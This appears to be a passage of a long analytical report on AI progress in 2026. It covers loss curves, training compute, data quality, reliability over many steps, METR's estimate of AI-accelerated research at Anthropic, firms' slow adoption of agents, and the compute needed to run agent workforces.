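Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which starts with Claude 1. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That supports gw's account, since a company without a backlog would have less catching up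 to do.

Kaplan considers loss excellent for predicting a model's strength after pretraining, but says it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a limit based on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also objects, in the same report, that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior.

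Loss and index score sometimes improve together. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models at the end of Anthropic's loss curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the others and a clearly higher index score than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

According to the same article, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under five times the estimate for GPT-4 and under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Anthropic therefore produced some of the world's best agents with smaller training runs than other developers were already doing by mid-2025.

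This lowers the likely effective compute behind current agents. If efficiency improved threefold a year after GPT-4, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 has about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4. The largest run one site could support would have 4.2 orders of magnitude more. Either Anthropic's methods have improved much faster than threefold a year, or today's agents needed less effective compute than one would guess from the size of the largest data centres. Either way, a developer could still train a much larger model with the same methods, and nobody outside the companies knows how well it would do office work.

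McCandlish's figure is for "most" models, so the largest may be exceptions. It also covers single training runs and leaves out the experiments before them, which can use more compute than the final run.

### Better data or better designs

Better data, rather than raw compute, may have produced some of these gains. In Patel and Han's experiment on small models, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 saved more than three times as much compute as improvements in model design. The earliest combination they tested paired GPT-2's design with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest paired the design of OLMo 2, an openly published model, with UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained filter to keep the text most likely to improve a model.

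The models were compared on ten benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model trained on one kind of text has an advantage in predicting that text. The improvements from better data and better design were mostly independent. The sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better dataset helped an old design about as much as it helped a new one.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that design matters less. Many new designs make a large run possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, without making a small run more efficient. A 10¹⁹ FLOP experiment doesn't measure this benefit. Careful filtering may also matter less for a large model, which can learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Both problems would make the experiment overstate the importance of data at full scale.

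Patel later said that data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without subject expertise. That is encouraging for general ability, but less so for unwritten knowledge about a firm. The ten benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice, which makes them very unlike a client project.

The contributions of compute, data and algorithms probably can't be separated precisely. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, perhaps ten or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. Methods that save more on larger runs, as in Davidson's example, make the contributions even harder to separate.

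### What another gain in accuracy costs

The ideal way to connect this to work would be to give the same office tasks to models from one family that differ only in size. The main public tests don't do this. For example, GDPx covers both Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but those models also differ in when and how Anthropic trained them. The closest comparison is Sinha and colleagues' study, in which larger models got further through a long series of simple steps.

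*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for and has people handle whatever the system leaves uncertain. More accuracy saves more labour, but each further gain costs more than the last because data, training and model size all bring diminishing returns. Many firms therefore do best by automating a task only partly, even where full automation is technically possible.

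Suppose, for illustration, that a system's error rate falls as compute to the power −0.3. Halving the error rate would then take about ten times the compute. Going from 99% accuracy to 99.9% would take about 2,000 times the compute, for a gain of less than one percentage point. A firm may find it much cheaper to pay someone to correct the remaining 1%.

Li and colleagues tested the model on computer vision, which has plenty of scaling data. They identified 420 tasks with a visual component in 263 occupations and used a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurate the work had to be. If each firm built its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for only about 11% of the pay for those tasks, and most of the savings would come from partial automation.

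The result doesn't carry over directly to office agents, because general language models are built for many firms to share. In the model, firms that share a system also share its development cost, which makes it worthwhile to automate many more tasks and most of the work in each. Li and colleagues still expect people to keep doing part of many complex tasks in the long run, so an employer would have an AI assistant rather than an AI remote worker.

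### Why small gains matter over many steps

The extra fraction of a percentage point can matter far more in a job than on a single task, because errors compound, as they did in Boaz's 20-step conversation. With no corrections, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds at a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Success on each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
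|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | less than 0.01% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets AI complete assignments ten times as long. Expensive training can therefore be worthwhile, particularly when one developer can spread the cost over millions of users.

The improvement also helps most over a limited range. For a 100-step assignment, another tenfold cut in errors raises success from 90% to 99%, a much smaller gain for what may be another 2,000-fold increase in compute. For a 1,000-step assignment, the same cut raises success from 37% to 90%. Whether the extra compute matters to an employer therefore depends on how long the work runs before someone checks it.

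Ord found that a model in which the chance of failure compounds as tasks get longer fits METR's data reasonably well. The model implies that high reliability is much harder to achieve than a long time horizon suggests. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, it would complete 99% of tasks only when they take a person about 35 minutes.

Unlike in the calculation, agents doing real work can catch their own mistakes. An agent that fixed nine out of ten of its errors would raise its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% without any more training compute, so a good way of checking work could improve reliability as much as several orders of magnitude more training compute. But in Epoch AI's tests, agents tended to prefer their own output to better work, and a second copy of the same model may miss the same errors.

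Steps also differ in difficulty, and average reliability doesn't show this. A model might be 99.99% reliable at matching invoices and still get every December's accounts wrong because it has no information about the warehouse's late sign-offs.

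## Whether AI-run research can replace further scaling

If cutting a model's errors tenfold takes thousands of times more compute, a developer may do better to look for a training method that gets the same result on the chips it already has. AI models could do much of this research. They would need to be good enough at AI research to work out how to train a model that can do a clerk's job, even if they couldn't do that job themselves.

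### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel came to accept this argument in the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. He expects automated research to produce several generations of progress in one year, when each generation used to take two or three years. As a result, he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

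Patel's main evidence is how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics. Toby Ord objects that models prove things well but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want proofs only as a means of understanding their subject, whereas a developer mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. An experiment can show that even if no one understands why the change works.

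Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Other researchers had already found that attention, one of its main components, helps a model carry information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that tries combinations of known ideas might therefore find the next such design sooner than people would. But it is much easier to see which ideas belong together after someone has combined them. Checking a training method also takes much more compute than checking a proof, because it requires training a model.

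AI companies are using far more AI in their research. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure AI use, and research progress could have sped up by much less.

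### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed-up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

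METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

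Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump to the Mythos models, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. METR was therefore mostly measuring people doing research with AI's help, which is some way short of AI-run research.

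Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

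METR does not seem to have had a financial reason to favor Anthropic. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access and free tokens, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

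Anthropic has made a similar statement to investors. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing as saying that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

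### Other explanations for the speed-up

The main rival explanation is nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then. And if the industry had sped up once from reinforcement learning and again from AI-assisted research, the best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

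This explains the public scores at least as well as METR's account does. It could also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier rate. But METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still thought AI was the main cause of the current pace. Both accounts can be partly right if reinforcement learning started the speed-up and AI has kept it going.

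Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of compute spending. But progress needn't slow then if AI-assisted research is now the main reason it has sped up.

Karthik Tadepalli suggests another cause, which matters more for whether research can replace scaling. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt:

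software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both research labour and research compute doubles progress, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain. If AI and the extra chips it justified together account for METR's 80%, AI's own share is 55% of that, or about 44%. Tadepalli's estimate is also under half. If this is right, AI has made research compute more valuable, which would give companies a reason to buy more of it.

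### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research group Forethought, asks whether AI's contribution could keep growing even if a company stopped adding chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop:

better models → more research labour → more total research effort → better models

Total research effort means labour and experiments combined. METR's findings bear on each arrow, but not equally.

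Davidson changed his mind most about how much labour better models provide. Anthropic's index scores rose in one year by about as much as they normally would in two, and that improvement seems to have added far more labour than he would have expected.

In Cotra's calculation, doubling the pace implies so much labour because algorithms must supply all the extra growth. Effective compute has recently grown 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, of which algorithms supply 0.5. To double this growth rate without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must supply about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, roughly 3.5 times as much as they do now. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

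She assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Finding improvements two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she thinks the current figure may be about ten times, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day.

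Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Kwa (2026), also at METR, instead estimates the gain from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and no wordier, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. A doubling in spring and a tenfold gain in autumn could both be true, but the public evidence doesn't establish either.

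If algorithms did improve by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, they would raise effective compute by three orders of magnitude in under two years. Larger training runs would take until 2031 to provide the same gain, even at the fastest growth rate considered earlier. This is the strongest reason to think research could substitute for scale, but it assumes that the index tracks effective compute and that the rate of improvement lasts.

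Whether the rate lasts depends on the last arrow, from effort to better models. Forecasters describe this link with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the research a fixed set of chips can do. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, because in that case ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. In the table, the first doubling takes a month, a figure chosen only for illustration.

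| Returns to research (r) | Length of fifth doubling | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 months | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.4 months | 3.3 months | 4.4 months |

Even the slowing loop in the top row gives one and a half orders of magnitude within a year. That might be enough if AI is one generation away from doing office work, but it would fall far short of GATE's central estimate. Davidson argues that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress never accelerated further.

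In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He based this partly on seeing no sign of acceleration when he published it in September, and METR's results from Anthropic's internal models have since weakened that part of his case. His point about diminishing returns doesn't depend on it. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026), he adds that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. A million extra AI researchers may therefore contribute far less than one would expect from their number.

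### Experiments need chips

A shortage of chips for experiments could also limit how much extra research labour speeds up progress. Suppose a typical experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week and a company has 100,000 chips for research. It can run 100 experiments a week, whether its researchers have 200 ideas to test or 20,000. More labour still helps, because AI can find faults in the code before a run starts, stop runs that are clearly failing and choose more promising ideas. But at some point the company knows which 100 experiments it wants to run and has to wait for the results.

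In Greenblatt's equation, ten times the labour with the same research compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and 100 times the labour makes it about 13 times as fast. The equation sets no upper limit on the speed of progress, so it may overestimate the speed when labour is very plentiful. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme view, that more labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The findings don't test the more moderate view that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace.

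METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) had also identified the time needed to train new systems as a possible limit. If a large training run takes three months, a company can complete only four consecutive runs a year, however quickly its AI researchers think of improvements.

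### Methods that work only at large scale

Small experiments don't always predict what happens in large runs, which limits how much they can ease the shortage of chips. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, gives the examples of the transformer and the mixture of experts, which pay off only at large scale. An automated researcher with a small budget might test such a method, find no benefit and drop it.

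The larger each test is, the fewer a company can run. The biggest site of late 2026 can perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Used only for tests, it could run 50,000 of 10²³ FLOP, the scale of GPT-3, but only 50 of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the method that lets a model learn on the job shows its value only at that larger scale, a company could try about 200 candidates a year, and AI researchers would speed up the search mainly by choosing candidates well. Trying more would take more chips, so further scaling would still be necessary.

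Davidson points out that some measured progress on algorithms comes from larger training runs, which also affects r. Chips would stay roughly fixed during a software-driven acceleration, so r would be lower than past records suggest.

He thinks this correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for training runs to grow much. In his invented example, a company's methods become about three times as efficient in a year, and holding compute at the first year's level lowers that gain only to 2.5 times. This is a reasonable answer to the measurement problem, but it doesn't show that researchers would have found the same methods without the larger runs, and only the companies have the data to check.

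### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how likely a software-only acceleration is, in which AI keeps improving its use of a fixed pool of chips for many orders of magnitude. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years and thought the evidence was too thin to justify more. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

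Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to fade fairly quickly after that. On this view, nobody needs to know in advance how to make a model that learns like an employee, because automated researchers will find out. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that their probabilities aren't very far apart, and even Erdil's is high for something so disruptive.

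Forecasts by Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project have moved closer to his since METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. "Superhuman" here roughly means that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. The forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

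They back this up with several extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extrapolations rely heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those would affect most of them. They take METR's result to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They concluded that their model was wrong, but METR's estimate could also be too high.

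Progress in 2027 should help show which of the two men is right. Kokotajlo's case would be much stronger if, by the middle of the year, the index were rising three or four times as fast as it did before 2025, while training and experiment compute grew no faster than before. It would be stronger still if other developers showed the same pattern and if methods that AI found in small experiments kept their advantage in full-size runs.

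Erdil's case would be stronger if AI took over most of the research work and progress stayed at about twice the old rate, because that would suggest that something other than labour was limiting progress. If progress returned to the old rate as reinforcement learning matured, that would support nostalgebraist's explanation and, with it, Erdil's caution. A slowdown at Anthropic alone would be weak evidence, because the company has deliberately delayed its next model.

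Some impressive results would fit both men's forecasts. Erdil himself expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. A model that mastered every game would suggest progress in learning in unfamiliar settings, but it wouldn't show whose forecast is right.

Companies could make the test's results much easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs and how a company allocates its compute. If companies published these figures every quarter alongside index scores, readers could tell whether progress had sped up because of AI's labour or because of more chips for experiments. They couldn't tell from the figures whether the research was producing models that were better at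 office work. To find out, a developer would need to run a months-long job trial like the one proposed earlier for testing scale, but with models of the same size trained by old and new methods.

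## What slow adoption says about the models

Employers informally test AI agents against people whenever they choose between filling a vacancy and using an agent. Most still hire people for office jobs, and some skeptics conclude that the models can't do the work. If a model could do the whole job of a clerk who costs $50,000 a year for $5,000, a firm that kept its clerks would soon lose business to one that replaced them.

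In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel called slow diffusion an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities. He argued that a truly human-like AI should be easier for a firm to take on than a person. The AI could read all the firm's messages and files within minutes, and the firm could copy one that had already done the job well instead of risking another unknown hire.

### Why use can lag behind ability

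The usual reply is that firms change slowly even when a technology works. Elon Musk, for example, blamed inertia. Anthropic found in March 2026 that people were using AI for only a fraction of the work it could feasibly do. According to the London newspaper City AM, the company thought this gap could last for years because of legal constraints, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems and the need for human oversight.

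Someone at the clerk's firm would have to decide whether an agent may approve payments, give it accounts on the invoicing and banking systems, and decide who covers the loss if it sends $40,000 to a fraudster. The auditors might want a named person's signature. Colleagues who used to stop at the clerk's desk with a question would have to put it in writing.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates how much such costs matter for computer vision. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each and could use a camera system to check its ingredients. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of their work, so the system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Across the economy, AI could technically do 80% of vision tasks, but firms would save money by automating only 23% of them, measured by pay. That 23% could rise to 88% if providers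 sold shared systems to whole industries at competitive prices. The estimates predate today's agents and don't cover language models, but they show that the cost of fitting a system to each firm can greatly limit the use of a technology that works.

A drop-in remote worker would avoid most of that cost by definition. Firms take on remote contractors all the time without rebuilding their software. They create a login, share some files and explain the job on a call. Some obstacles would remain, because an AI can't sign a contract, carry insurance or hold a professional license. Managers would probably also want to watch an unfamiliar kind of worker for some months before trusting it with payments.

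Slow adoption is good evidence that nobody yet sells an AI that can serve as a drop-in remote worker. It is much weaker evidence that no general knowledge-work agent exists, because such an agent might do a whole job well once a firm has given it access to internal systems and reorganized the work.

### What 58 companies told Anthropic

The most detailed recent evidence on what happens inside firms comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). Three of the company's researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and start-ups. The interviews were anonymous, and the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy, as Faisal explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). As Anthropic customers, these companies are probably keener on AI than most.

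虎嗅's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that only two of the companies had eliminated positions through automation and laid people off. Another five had dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI. But two-thirds were hiring less because of AI. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs unfilled after people resigned. Ten companies had hired more, mainly to introduce the tools.

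A company can cut hiring without having an AI that does anyone's whole job. One firm in the study deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules. The firm hoped to double each reviewer's output, and it cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Suppose a firm has 100 reviewers, expects its workload to double, and would normally hire 100 more. If the agent lets each reviewer handle 1.9 times as many documents, the firm needs only about five more reviewers, although people still review every document.

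The cuts to outsourcing look more like real replacement. Nine companies had reduced contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, much of it overseas. One financial firm dropped more than 100 offshore data and development contractors. An executive who had fired an overseas design company said AI did the work faster, better and more cheaply. Outsourced work depends least on knowing the firm. Firms have also already separated it from the rest of the business and arranged for outsiders to do it remotely, so an AI can take it over with little reorganization.

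Start-ups have few old routines to change. The six that gave an estimate said they would need, on average, four times as many employees without AI. One chief operating officer spent 90% of the operating budget on AI tokens and 10% on people. If the estimates are right, AI can do much of a young company's work, but not the part its employees still do.

Some obstacles that companies described had little to do with the models. To automate an expert's work, a firm often needs that expert to write the prompts and judge the results, and one employee compared cooperating to building their own coffin. At the firm with the document checker, some reviewers finished in two minutes while others still took more than ten, so managers considered offering gift cards for faster work. A law firm gave up on building its own recruitment software with AI because it would have had to maintain the software, and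 a commercial program costs only $30 to $100 a month.

Other complaints were about the quality of the AI's work. A chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. A chief technology officer called Claude a terrible product manager, because deciding which features matter depends heavily on taste.

Many obstacles to adoption lie partly with the company and partly with the model. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but it dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them. An AI that could handle customer support on its own would have solved that problem.

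The interviewees tended to get the most value where they had reorganized work around AI. At a construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning and write a daily report for clients. Agents can now do this, and the managers spend the time discussing bigger problems with clients. This example is the study's best support for the view that existing models could do more if firms changed how they work, though the company still employs the managers.

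Anthropic is a useful comparison because it has early access to its models and knows how to use them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, and junior jobs made up a smaller share of technical hiring. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Part of the problem is reliability, since employees could read less of that output if they trusted their agents as managers trust reliable staff.

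### Employment and productivity across the economy

National figures show that AI has replaced few workers so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judge the effects on the US labor market to be small and somewhat mixed. They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come. They report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it offers little evidence about the newest models.

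The evidence on young workers is the most suggestive. Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen behind that of their peers, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed fairly stable or kept growing, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. One would expect this if AI were taking over the simpler tasks that firms give to beginners. But the researchers leave open how much of the change AI caused, and a Brookings review calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

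Firms that use AI heavily don't seem to be shrinking. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which the biggest spenders on AI were adding employees. *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* (Hale, 2026) puts the increase at intensive adopters at about 10% over two years. Growing firms have more money for both software and staff, so these figures don't show that AI creates jobs. But they are some evidence that agents can't yet do whole jobs, because if they could, the heaviest users would have the least need to hire.

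Productivity figures are no clearer. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes AI is beginning to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He separates this from the effect of data center spending, which he estimates has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Building a data center adds to demand even if the agents running in it do nothing useful.

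In July, Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, 2026). That is roughly the gain from one worker in 200 handing over all their work to AI at no cost. He thought perhaps 10% of firms had learned to get large gains, while most had barely begun and some had become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI. In his view, firms use only a small part of what existing models can do. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that he saw no AI miracle in the figures.

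Official industry data are consistent with both opinions. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels find that AI is associated with higher productivity in their main model, but the result is less robust when they change their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compare firms that adopted coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output and employment changed by less. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Firms could reduce the review backlog by hiring more reviewers or changing how they review code, which would take time. The backlog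 would also be smaller if the agents' code needed fewer corrections.

### The compute needed to run a workforce

Even a perfect model could replace only as many people as the available chips could support. The model in the earlier example performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second while it writes. A million copies running for three months would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, a sixth of the largest training run that one site could support in late 2026. A hundred million copies would perform 16 times as many operations as that run in the same time.

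When GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, Epoch AI estimated that the company could run the equivalent of 7 million human workers on tasks the model could do. Epoch divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens OpenAI's chips could produce in a day by the number needed to match a person's working day. The estimate ranged from 400,000 workers to about 300 million. If the middle figure is right, a shortage of chips would have kept even a perfect GPT-5 out of most offices, but people would still have noticed it replacing 7 million workers.

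The supply of hardware for running AI agents is growing quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's estimate that hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Epoch AI used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build. It then multiplied this number by how many agents each chip can run at once, counting one continuously running session of a model as one agent.

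An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. On this basis, the most capable agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which implies about 33 million to 167 million agents. The US has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people working full time.

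Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports an Nvidia benchmark result of 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip. If DeepSeek's model runs at about that density, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million chips, and each chip could run one to five of the most capable agents.

These figures count hours rather than finished work. Agents can work much faster than people, but they may need several attempts, or a team, to do what one person does. In Latent Space's tests, GPT-6 Astra often managed 20 to 50 other agents. The table shows how the size of the workforce depends on how many agent hours it takes to replace one hour of a person's work.

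| Agent hours per hour of human work | Full-time workers matched, most capable models | Full-time workers matched, cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 million to 700 million | 8 billion |
| 5 | 28 million to 140 million | 1.6 billion |
| 50 | 2.8 million to 14 million | 160 million |

At 50 agent hours, the most capable models could match at most 14% of US knowledge workers. The cheaper model could still match all of them in theory, but only in jobs it can do.

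Cost per task matters to employers in the same way. Epoch AI calculated that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 with a software engineer and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. Checking can use up much of that saving. Suppose the tokens for an hour-long task cost $10, an employee paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each result, and half the results are acceptable. Each acceptable result then costs $50, only $10 less than paying the employee to do the task. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the cost falls to $32. If token prices stay the same but 90% of results are acceptable, it falls to $28.

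Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology did. Cheaper tokens make more tasks worth automating, but they don't reduce the time people spend checking the output, so reliability will matter more as prices fall.

A shortage of chips may be holding back some adoption for now. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, even though *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that capacity for agents rose 4.6-fold in a year.

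The shortage could turn into a glut. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To close the gap, developers would have to find much more work for agents than the trend implies or accept lower prices.

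### Which patterns would count as evidence

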